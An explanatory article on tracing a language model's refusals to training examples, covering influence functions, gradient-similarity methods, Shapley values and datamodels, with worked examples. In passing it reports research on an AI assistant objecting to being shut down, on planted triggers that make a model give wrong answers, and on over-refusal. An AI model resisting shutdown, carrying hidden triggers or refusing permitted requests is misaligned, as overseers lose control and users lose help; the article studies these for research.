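# Tracing a Language Model's Safety Behaviors to Specific Training Examples

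## What does it mean to trace a refusal to training examples?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, get nearly all their behavior from examples. They are trained first on trillions of words of text, then on a much smaller set of sample conversations and judgments about which answers are better. Part of the cause of a good or bad behavior is therefore in that data, and attribution methods try to locate it. The idea comes from 1970s statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

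Suppose a user asks Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a small chat model, how to build a pipe bomb, and the model replies that it can't help with that. Which of its training examples made it decline? Outsiders can't investigate this question for most commercial models because the companies don't release their training data. But the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit research institute that developed Olmo 3, released the data, the code and saved copies of the model for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

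### Where a model learns to refuse

The word "example" means something different at each stage. The counts below come from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Stage | What one example is | Amount for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A passage of text to predict | 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | A prompt with the response to imitate | 2,152,112 prompts |
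| Preference training, by direct preference optimization (DPO) | A prompt with a better and a worse response | 259,922 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | A prompt with a rule for scoring whatever the model answers | 171,950 prompts |

Pretraining text includes chemistry lessons, news of bombings, and people turning down requests. Hardly any of this text was written to teach refusal, but any of it could affect what the model later refuses. Toward the end of pretraining, Ai2 also mixed in instructions paired with answers, which makes this phase harder to separate from the next.

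In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used 100 SFT examples of refusal, each pairing a harmful request with a response that opened with "I can't provide this," alongside 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. In the Olmo 3 SFT data, 110,295 prompts, about 5 percent, have a safety label. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and others, says that roughly this share is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

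Preference data pairs a better response with a worse one for the same prompt. DPO trains on these pairs directly, without first building a second model to score answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, the developers marked a safe response as better than an unsafe one when the prompt was harmful, and a helpful response as better than a needless refusal when the prompt was safe. In many Olmo 3 pairs, the better response instead comes from a large model and the worse one from a small model, whatever the topic. A pair about weapons may then contrast a fluent refusal with a clumsy one, so the 26,671 safety prompts at this stage may not all teach the model to refuse.

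In RL the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for them, so much of the training text does not exist before training starts. Olmo 3's RL prompts cover instruction following, math, coding and general chat, with no safety category. The training procedure discards any prompt whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, because equal rewards give no direction for improvement. So whether an RL prompt influenced the model depends on how the model answered it at that point in the run.

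Tests of the saved copies show roughly when the refusals appeared. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested each released copy of the 7B model on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. The rate fell to 8.9 percent after a first round of SFT on answers with written-out reasoning, and to 3.0 percent after a second round on direct answers. DPO raised it again, and it was 3.9 percent in the final model, after RL.

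The gain from each round of SFT depends partly on the order of training. The first round added 30 points and the second added 6, but the second started with a model that already refused most of these requests, so there was less left to change. Training on the same data in the opposite order might have reversed the gains. The results also depend on the test. On Ai2's own safety benchmarks, the 7B model's score rose slightly with DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, and fell to 87.6 after RL.

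The SFT figures also don't rule out a role for pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave versions of one model identical SFT and DPO and varied only the last stretch of pretraining data. The versions still differed in how they refused at the end. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) deliberately teaches safety before SFT, then fine-tunes on 10,000 general prompts with no safety examples to test whether the safety behavior persists. If it does, a search of only the SFT data would not find the source of a refusal.

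### How an example changes a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its output, about 7 billion of them in this case. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For an SFT example the loss is

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model gives "can't" a probability of 0.5 at its place in a refusal, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99 it adds only 0.01.

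The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, usually for a batch of examples at once, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each example affects the model through its gradients, so most practical attribution methods start from them. An example the model already predicts well usually has a small gradient, so it changes the parameters very little.

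### The counterfactual question

"Which examples made the model decline?" is a question about a training run that never took place. Had the example been absent, how would the behavior differ? Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that the question has a definite answer only after one fixes a behavior, a change to the data and a way of training the alternative model. The influence of an example is then

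influence = average of [B(alternative model) − B(actual model)]

where B is a number that stands for the behavior on a given prompt, such as the log-probability of a refusal. This number is the target function. The average runs over the randomness of training. When the change is the removal of one example and the alternative model comes from full retraining, the result is the leave-one-out effect. A negative value means that the example supported the behavior, because B drops without it.

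Safety behaviors include refusal, which means declining a harmful request, and harmlessness, which covers everything a model says that could help or hurt someone, including answers that comply in part or steer toward something safer. They also include honest abstention, which means admitting to a lack of knowledge or means. Olmo 3's tool-use data, for example, contain conversations in which the assistant declines because it lacks information or a suitable tool. Other behaviors are failures, such as complying with a harmful request. Habibi and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused only 62.7 percent of their harmful prompts. A model may also decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, or become harmful across many topics after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data, which is called emergent misalignment. One refusal demonstration can reduce harmful compliance and increase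 over-refusal at the same time, so a score always applies to a particular example and a particular behavior.

Tracing a refusal also requires specifying how the training data would change. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if one removed or reweighted a training example. Those two changes can give different results. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier of clothing images and ranked its training examples twice, by the effect of removing each one and by the effect of giving each one extra weight. The rankings differed, and approximation error could not be the cause because the classifier was small enough for them to compute the alternative models exactly. For refusals, one could also replace the refusal with a compliant answer, which would presumably weaken the model's refusals more than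 deleting the example would.

Nobody can answer the leave-one-out question directly for Olmo 3, because it would take a new training run for each of millions of examples. At small scale it is possible but laborious. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 of them to remove one at a time. Removing one sequence has so small an effect that the randomness of training can hide it, so *LoRIF* repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. Measuring 50 examples took 51 models per seed, or 2,550 training runs. Attribution methods avoid this retraining by estimating the effect of each example. The estimate, called an attribution score, can be wrong.

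### One refusal among hundreds

Even a perfect leave-one-out measurement can mislead, because refusal demonstrations resemble one another. For example, if a model refuses some request 40 percent of the time with no demonstrations, and each near-identical demonstration closes 1 percent of the remaining gap to 100 percent, the model would refuse 99.6 percent of the time after 500 demonstrations. Retraining without one of them would lower the rate by 0.004 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect, while retraining without all 500 would lower it by almost 60 points. The 500 leave-one-out effects would add up to 2 points, about a thirtieth of the demonstrations' combined effect.

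The numbers are invented, but one should expect this pattern when later copies have small gradients. Real refusals can be very repetitive. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 144 times without giving a reason, and 72 percent of those refusals were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." These are outputs rather than training examples, and newer models vary their wording more. Still, a model that uses one stock sentence was probably trained on many copies of it.

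Examples can also depend on each other in the opposite way. Perhaps the model declines the pipe-bomb request only because one text taught it what a pipe bomb is and another taught it to refuse help with explosives. Removing either text would then end the refusal, so adding up the two effects would count the refusal twice.

The remedy is to ask about groups of examples. *GUDA* (2026), which deals with image generators, defines a group's influence as the difference between a model trained on everything and one trained on everything except the group. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, plants false facts in the training data, removes the ten highest-scoring examples for each entity concerned, retrains the model, and counts how often it still repeats the falsehood. For refusals, asking about a group is generally more informative than asking about a single example, but someone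 has to decide what the group includes. All refusals with the same opening, all prompts about weapons, and all examples from one dataset are different groups, and each can have a different effect.

### Resemblance and records of origin

Searching the training data for text that resembles a refusal is quicker, but it may find examples that share the refusal's wording and contributed little to it. For the pipe-bomb refusal, the search will return many sentences beginning "I can't", including one in which an assistant explains that it has no tool for checking train times.

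Li and colleagues measured this kind of error. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions and planted a trigger that led to wrong answers in certain contexts. Other training examples contained the same trigger in harmless contexts, with correct answers. A method that ranked examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations wrongly flagged 21 percent of these harmless examples, compared with 10 percent for random selection. The method matched examples on the trigger, which also appeared in the examples that taught the wrong answers.

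A training passage can also influence a reply that shares few words with it. Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the passages with the highest influence scores had little in common with the reply beyond short strings; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, which a search for matching words would have missed. The scores are estimates computed only on the pretrained models, and Grosse and colleagues warn that such estimates can match the results of actual retraining poorly.

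Provenance, the record of where data came from, is different from attribution. Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" in its *Olmo 3* announcement of November 2025, and the release shows that 49,965 of the SFT prompts come from a collection called WildJailbreak. Attribution needs such records because it can't score examples that nobody kept. But the record alone doesn't show whether those prompts changed the model's answer about pipe bombs.

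### What people want the scores for

The most immediate use of tracing is to repair the model. Ai2 described in September 2026 how the interpretability company Goodfire traced unwanted behavior from preference training back to individual examples in Ai2's open data and then tested targeted fixes. Habibi and colleagues retrained their model without the pairs that mainly affected something other than the intended target, and accuracy was up to 4.5 percentage points higher than with the full set. Inaccurate scores matter less for repair because the engineer can change the data, retrain and check whether the behavior changed.

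An audit aims to find out what a model's behavior depends on, for instance whether the model refuses because of a broad set of examples about harm or because of one stock phrase attached to a few alarming words. Retraining the model to check the scores may be too expensive, so an auditor needs scores that are accurate without that check. The scores also have to cover both the pretraining data and the smaller datasets used later.

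Paying contributors requires the most precision, because each person's share has to be a specific sum of money. If 500 people had each written one of the near-identical refusals above, each of them would earn almost nothing under leave-one-out scores, even though together they taught the model to refuse.

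## How do influence functions score a training example?

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. It uses calculus to find how the trained parameters would respond to a slight change in the example's weight in the training loss, rather than to the example's removal. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treated influence as essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimate. Koh and Liang (2017) applied this derivative to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

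### From a small weight to a score

Let θ be the model's parameters and J(θ) the average loss over its N training examples. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimize J. The gradient of J is then zero at θ*.

Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimize

J(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ)

where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z. Call the new minimum θ* + Δ. The gradient has to be zero there as well:

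∇J(θ* + Δ) + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

Over a short distance Δ, the gradient of J goes from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around θ*. The gradient of ℓ changes too, but ε multiplies that change and makes it small enough to ignore. This leaves

HΔ + ε·∇ℓ = 0, and therefore Δ = −ε·H⁻¹·∇ℓ

The last step carries the shift over to the target function f, for instance the log-probability of the pipe-bomb refusal. For a small shift, f changes by ∇f·Δ. Dividing by ε gives the attribution score:

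score = −∇f·H⁻¹·∇ℓ

A positive score means extra weight on the example would raise f. Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing it means setting ε to −1/N, and the predicted leave-one-out effect is −score/N.

Any quantity with a gradient can serve as f. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) used the average log-probability of declining to answer 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. In one SFT example with a high positive score, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because she is fictional.

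Grosse and colleagues scale their scores so that a score of 1 means one more copy of a passage in the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight replies they plotted had a passage that scored above 1. They concluded that the model had learned these replies from many passages together.

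### A case small enough to check

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the data 0, 1, 1 and 6 with loss ½(x − θ)² on each data point x. The best fit is the mean, 2. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H = 1. If the target function f is θ itself, then ∇f = 1.

For the data point 6, the gradient of the loss is θ − x = 2 − 6 = −4, and the score is −1 · 1 · (−4) = 4. Removing the 6 should therefore move the mean by −4/4 = −1. The mean of the remaining points, 0, 1 and 1, is 0.67, so the actual shift is −1.33. The estimates for removing each of the other points also have the right sign but are too small in magnitude.

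| Removed | Predicted shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| One of the 1s | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.33 |
| Both 1s | +0.50 | +1.00 |

Every single-point prediction has the right sign and rank but is a quarter too small. The formula keeps the curvature fixed at 1, but removing one of the four points reduces it by a quarter, so the mean shifts more than predicted. Dividing the predicted −1 by ¾ gives the true shift, −1.33. With a million data points, this error would be about one part in a million. It grows again when a large group is removed at once, which matters when the group is many similar refusals. For example, the prediction for removing both 1s is only half the true shift.

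### Why curvature can reverse a ranking

With one parameter the Hessian is only a scale factor. With two or more it can change which example comes first. Suppose the loss curves steeply in one direction and gently in the other:

- H = diag(10, 0.1)
- gradient of the target function: (1, 1)
- gradient of example A: (2, 0)
- gradient of example B: (0, 0.5)

Without the Hessian, the plain dot products are 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so A looks four times as important. The inverse Hessian divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. The sizes become 2/10 = 0.2 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, which makes B 25 times as important as A. Both scores are negative, since extra weight on either example would lower f.

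A direction is steep when moving the parameters along it would raise the loss on many other training examples. That increase limits the move, so A's large gradient shifts the parameters only a little. Moving along the flat direction affects the loss on few examples, so B can push the parameters a long way along it.

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to the hospital. They left only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The weight on the "child" feature didn't stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when they computed influence on the prediction for a misjudged child, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much as the next most influential patient,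 probably because almost no other patients in the data constrained the model's predictions for children.

### Approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided forming it by solving for the single vector H⁻¹·∇f for each target function. They then took the dot product of that vector with the gradient of every training example. Grosse and colleagues note that the solver often needs thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The solver also has to run again for every new target function.

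Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, which relies on the fact that, for each token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact curvature would fill a table of 281 trillion numbers. An older approximation, K-FAC, replaces it with two tables of about 17 million numbers each by assuming that the inputs vary independently of the output gradients. EK-FAC keeps the directions K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each one from data. Applying the inverse is then mostly division, as in the example with A and B.

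EK-FAC gives a cruder picture of the loss because it treats the layers as independent, so it misses any curvature that involves two layers at once. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and scored only the layers that process each token separately. For a square layer like the one above, EK-FAC stores three numbers for every weight. Measuring the steepness takes another pass through data, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) skipped it in *Under the Influence* because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve the results.

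Treating layers separately makes the score a sum over layers and over the tokens of the training text. For a refusal demonstration, researchers could see how much of the score comes from the opening "I can't" and how much from the explanation after it. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading this breakdown too literally, because the gradient at one token carries information from the rest of the text.

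With EK-FAC, the Hessian takes little compute, so most of the compute goes to the training gradients. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. First, they kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which could discard influential passages that share few words with it. Second, they compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then scored all those queries in one pass through the data. They scanned at least 10 million passages this way, which was still only a fraction of the corpus.

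### Dropping the Hessian: TracIn and LESS

Some methods reduce computation by leaving out the Hessian. One training step on example z, with step size η, moves the parameters by −η·∇ℓ, so it changes f by about −η·∇f·∇ℓ. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these dot products over several copies of the model saved during training, so it can't be used if those copies weren't kept.

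TracIn adds up the immediate effects of the training steps taken on an example and leaves out how later training changes those effects. If ten later batches undo them, TracIn still counts them in full. It therefore estimates a different quantity than an influence function does, although it is often described as an influence function without the curvature.

LESS (Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data. The user supplies a few examples of the desired behavior, and LESS picks the training examples whose gradients point in the same direction. It adjusts the gradients for Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, and compares only their directions, since otherwise it would tend to favor short responses. Examples A and B above would tie at 0.71, although B is 25 times as important when the Hessian is included. This kind of ranking may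 be good enough for selecting data, but the scores don't predict how much the behavior would change.

### Storing compressed gradients: TrackStar, LoGra and LoRIF

An auditor with many questions about one model would rather compute the training gradients once and store them. Each full gradient is as large as the model, so the auditor has to compress them. TrackStar, LoGra and LoRIF all use random projection, which multiplies a long vector by a random matrix to get a short one. The dot product of two short vectors equals that of the long ones on average, with some noise.

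*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the compressed gradients in one pass over the data. It then scales every gradient to the same length so that a few passages with huge gradients don't dominate each list. Because of this scaling, the scores rank examples but don't predict the size of an effect, as with LESS. TrackStar handled an 8-billion-parameter model and 365 million pretraining passages, comparing each query with every candidate without a word search beforehand. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data.

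LoGra appeared in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), a paper aimed at crediting or paying the people who supply data. LoGra uses the same two vectors per token as K-FAC, the layer's input and the gradient at its output, but shortens each one before multiplying them, so it never computes the full gradient. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) shortened each vector to 32 numbers, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per layer instead of millions.

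*LoRIF* reduces storage further. The gradient of one example is usually close to a product of two vectors, so LoRIF can store those vectors (32 + 32 = 64 numbers) instead of the 1,024 numbers. It also keeps the curvature only in the steepest directions and treats all the others as equally flat. This simplification is sensible because, with light damping, correcting only the steep direction in the example above would already put B ahead of A.

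*LoRIF* compared these methods on GPT-2 small. It measured their quality by the rank correlation between the outputs predicted from the scores and the actual outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage (GiB) | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large version | 0.34 | 511 | 287 seconds |
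| LoGra | 0.31 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, small version | 0.21 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| Gradient similarity, finished model only | 0.06 | 575 | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC was the most accurate and by far the slowest, since it recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries. Stronger compression reduces accuracy. LoGra's fell from 0.31 to 0.14 when its storage fell from 575 to 36 GiB. Once the gradients were on disk, leaving out the curvature saved about a second but lost most of the accuracy.

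Repeatedly retraining a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on its SFT data would have taken too much compute, so *LoRIF* used an easier test. It trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the target response rose. Gradient similarity did much better on this test, with a rise of 0.41 percent compared with 0.55 percent for LoGra. The test favors gradient similarity because a gradient dot product closely predicts the effect of a single step. The small version of LoRIF reached 0.50 percent with a twentieth of LoGra's storage, and a larger version reached 0.99 percent with less than half. LoRIF also ran on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million SFT examples, but not on a pretraining corpus.

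Reddy and colleagues dropped the curvature from LoRIF for their own method, SimpleLoRIF, arguing that they only needed to rank examples. That argument is weak in general, because curvature can change the ranking, as it does for A and B. Dropping the curvature may still work for a particular dataset, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

### What the score measures in a neural network

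The derivation assumed that training reached the single lowest point of the loss, and that the loss curves upward from there in every direction. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. A large network also has many directions in which the loss hardly changes, where the inverse Hessian becomes very large, and some in which the loss curves downward. If the flat direction in the worked example had a curvature of −0.1, B's score would switch from −5 to +5, and B would appear to support the behavior it weakens.

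The standard fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and then add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that nothing gets divided by zero. Adding this constant is called damping. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the example, λ would be 0.505, and the sizes would become 0.19 for A and 0.83 for B. B still leads, but by about 4 to 1 instead of 25 to 1. The choice of λ can also change which training example ranks first, since A would lead for any λ above 3.2, as it does under plain gradient similarity.

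Koh and Liang tested a damped score on a small image network that had not finished training. The predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. But they tested only the 100 most influential examples, and after removing each one they continued training from the existing parameters.

That choice turns out to matter a great deal. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence scores and retraining to five sources:

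- Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from the one the score is computed around.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, which real retraining does not.
- An unfinished model keeps improving with more training, whether or not an example is missing.
- The formula is a straight-line approximation.
- The solver for the inverse Hessian is inexact.

The first three dominated in every neural network they tested. These are differences between two questions, and better computation would not remove them. Their reply to critics who had called influence functions fragile was that the damped score accurately measures something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes the parameters that minimize

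average of D(new predictions, old predictions) + ε·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the parameters at the point where training stopped, finished or not. D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the trained model. To estimate a removal, one makes ε slightly negative. The result is a model that has unlearned a little of example z while changing its other predictions, and its parameters, as little as possible.

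The evidence for this reading is strong in small networks. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, influence scores had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with continued training from the existing parameters, and 0.98 with the PBRF. Across five image networks, the correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Each network was tested with only 20 removals, so the −0.55 is weak evidence by itself, but the contrast with the PBRF is too large and too regular to be chance. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the damped score the exact influence for the PBRF. This is true for an infinitely small change in weight, but the straight-line error remains for a full removal. Grosse and colleagues also checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, including on a language model with 810 million parameters, and found that it did about as well as the slow iterative solver and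 better than gradient similarity.

Whether the reply is satisfying depends on the use. Bae and colleagues point out that finding mislabeled data doesn't require the exact result of retraining, and that the extra improvement of an unfinished model is a nuisance. But the question about the pipe-bomb refusal was whether the model would refuse if it had never seen some example. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned to refuse and holds most of its predictions in place. Grosse and colleagues expect it not to capture large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. If one early batch of refusals first gave the model a general concept of a harmful request, a score computed around the finished model could easily fail to reflect that batch's effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the original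 influence function as performing poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as one classical way around its assumptions.

### Following the training run: SOURCE and MAGIC

Another approach, called unrolling, is to differentiate the training run itself. Each step turns the current parameters into new ones by a known rule, so the chain rule can carry a small change in an example's weight through every later step.

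Suppose training on the four data points starts at θ = 0 and takes a single gradient step of size 0.5. The average gradient is −2, so θ moves to 1 and stops well short of the mean. The 6 contributed 0.75 of that move. Without its contribution, and with nothing else changed, θ would stop at 0.25. Unrolling predicts this shift of −0.75 exactly, but the influence formula predicts −1.25 because it uses only the endpoint θ = 1, where the gradient for the 6 is −5. After a second step, half of the earlier shift would remain and the 6 would contribute again. Unrolling accounts for both effects, while TracIn would count the first contribution in full.

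MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, computes this derivative essentially exactly by working backward through the whole training run. It doesn't assume that training converged or that the curvature is positive. However, the run must be replayable with the same data in the same order, and each new target function requires another backward pass, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training. The result applies only to that run and its random seed.

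SOURCE, introduced by Juhan Bae, Wu Lin and others in 2024, is a compromise between the ordinary influence formula and tracing every training step. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each, so that one formula can approximate the effect of thousands of steps. It needs checkpoints saved during training and a separate curvature estimate, such as EK-FAC, for each segment. Bae and colleagues designed it for models that haven't finished training and for models trained in several stages, as Olmo 3 was. The ordinary formula doesn't handle SFT examples well in multi-stage training, because the final parameters no longer minimize the SFT loss.

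Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that SOURCE and MAGIC may match the leave-one-out effect more closely, but they left both out of their experiments because neither scales well to many queries. An engineer investigating one serious failure might accept the extra computation, but it would probably be too much for someone who wants to score every refusal in a test set.

### Sampling nearby models: Bayesian influence functions

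Bayesian influence functions, which Philipp Kreer and colleagues proposed for large networks in 2025, avoid the Hessian in a different way. Imagine many models with parameters slightly different from the trained one, where those that fit the training data better are more common. If the refusal tends to be more likely in the models that have a lower loss on example z, then z probably supports the refusal. The predicted effect of removing z is the covariance of the two quantities across these models:

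predicted leave-one-out effect = Cov(f, ℓ)

For the data 0, 1, 1 and 6, the plausible values of θ follow a bell curve centered on 2 with a variance of ¼. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 6 is −1, which matches the earlier prediction. The two agree whenever the loss is bowl-shaped and f is close to linear, because the covariance then equals ∇f·H⁻¹·∇ℓ/N, the ordinary influence estimate.

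The two methods give different scores where the loss is not bowl-shaped, as in a real network. The covariance exists even where the Hessian has no inverse, and it can reflect more of the loss's shape than the curvature at one point. Estimating it requires only each sampled model's loss on the candidate examples, without storing training gradients.

Sampling requires computing the loss on every candidate example for every sampled model, and the scores depend on how wide a range of parameters the sampler covers. With 1,000 independent samples, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.03, which could hide the small effect of a single refusal among thousands. In practice, the sampler also has to stay close to the trained parameters. The scores are therefore based on models much like the finished one, and a model trained from scratch without the example may not be among them.

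## How do data Shapley and datamodels score a training example?

Data Shapley and datamodels compare many models, each trained on a different subset of the data, whereas influence functions and related methods work from a single training run. Comparing many models takes far more computation, but it needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss. It can also reveal the contribution of a refusal demonstration that has near-copies in the data, which leave-one-out scores miss.

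### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to machine learning, with training examples as the players. Let v(S) be the target function for a model trained only on the subset S, for instance its refusal rate on harmful requests. This literature calls v the utility. With n examples in total, the value of example z is

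φ(z) = sum over all subsets S without z of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)]

The last bracket is the marginal contribution of z, meaning how much v changes when z is added to the subset S. The weights in front make the Shapley value the average of this change over all possible orders of the training examples, where examples are added one at a time and the model is retrained after each addition.

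It satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to v(all the data) − v(no data).
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- Null player: an example that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two measures, an example's value is the sum of its values under each.

No other formula satisfies all four conditions. Leave-one-out scores satisfy the last three, as do all semivalues, the larger family of scores in which Wang and Jia (2022) place them in *Data Banzhaf*. Ghorbani and Zou listed only those three conditions and mistakenly rejected leave-one-out scores for failing to meet them. The axiomatic case for the Shapley value therefore rests on efficiency. An engineer ranking examples for deletion doesn't need that condition, which matters when dividing a sum of money among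 contributors because the shares must add up to the total.

### Three refusal demonstrations

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain three refusal demonstrations. A and B are duplicates, and C is different. Without any of them, the model never refuses. Including A, B, or both raises the refusal rate by 0.6, and including C raises it by another 0.2.

| | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 |
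| B | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other is still there, so the leave-one-out scores account for only 0.2 of the 0.8. An example's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three examples could be added. A adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its average is 0.3. C adds 0.2 in every order.

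The formula also handles the opposite case, the pipe-bomb refusal that depends on two texts together. Leave-one-out counts that refusal twice, once for each text, while the Shapley value gives each text half the credit.

However, a Shapley value does not predict the effect of removing the example. A ranks above C, yet deleting A has no effect and deleting C causes a drop of 0.2. The value also depends on the rest of the dataset. Adding a third copy of A would lower the values of A and B from 0.3 to 0.2, although neither example had changed. Shapley values suit the question of what taught the model to refuse, but they are a poor guide to which single example to delete.

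They also depend on how one defines v. Suppose a refusal demonstration has a value of 0.3 for harmlessness and −0.1 for helpfulness, because it causes some over-refusal. By additivity, its value is 0.1 if the two goals count equally. If helpfulness gets 80 percent of the weight, the value is −0.02 and the demonstration looks like bad data. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) use the same trade-off as their motivating example in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*. They then ranked the examples in eight classification datasets twice, first by their value for accuracy and then for F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. For Shapley values, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 on one dataset and −0.47 on another. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that small, reasonable changes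 to v can shift values substantially, and that people can exploit this with little effort.

### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a trained model's behavior from a list of which examples were in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the idea and mostly used the simplest version, a linear regression:

predicted v(S) = w₀ + sum of w(z) over the examples z in S

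To fit a datamodel, researchers train models on many random subsets of the training data, measure v for each, and find the weights that best predict the results. The weight w(z) is the attribution score of example z. Ilyas and colleagues also added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, because they expected each prediction to depend on only some of the training examples.

The three demonstrations have only eight subsets, so the regression can use all eight. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and the intercept w₀ is 0.15.

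| Training set | True v | Predicted v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 |
| A, or B | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0.95 |

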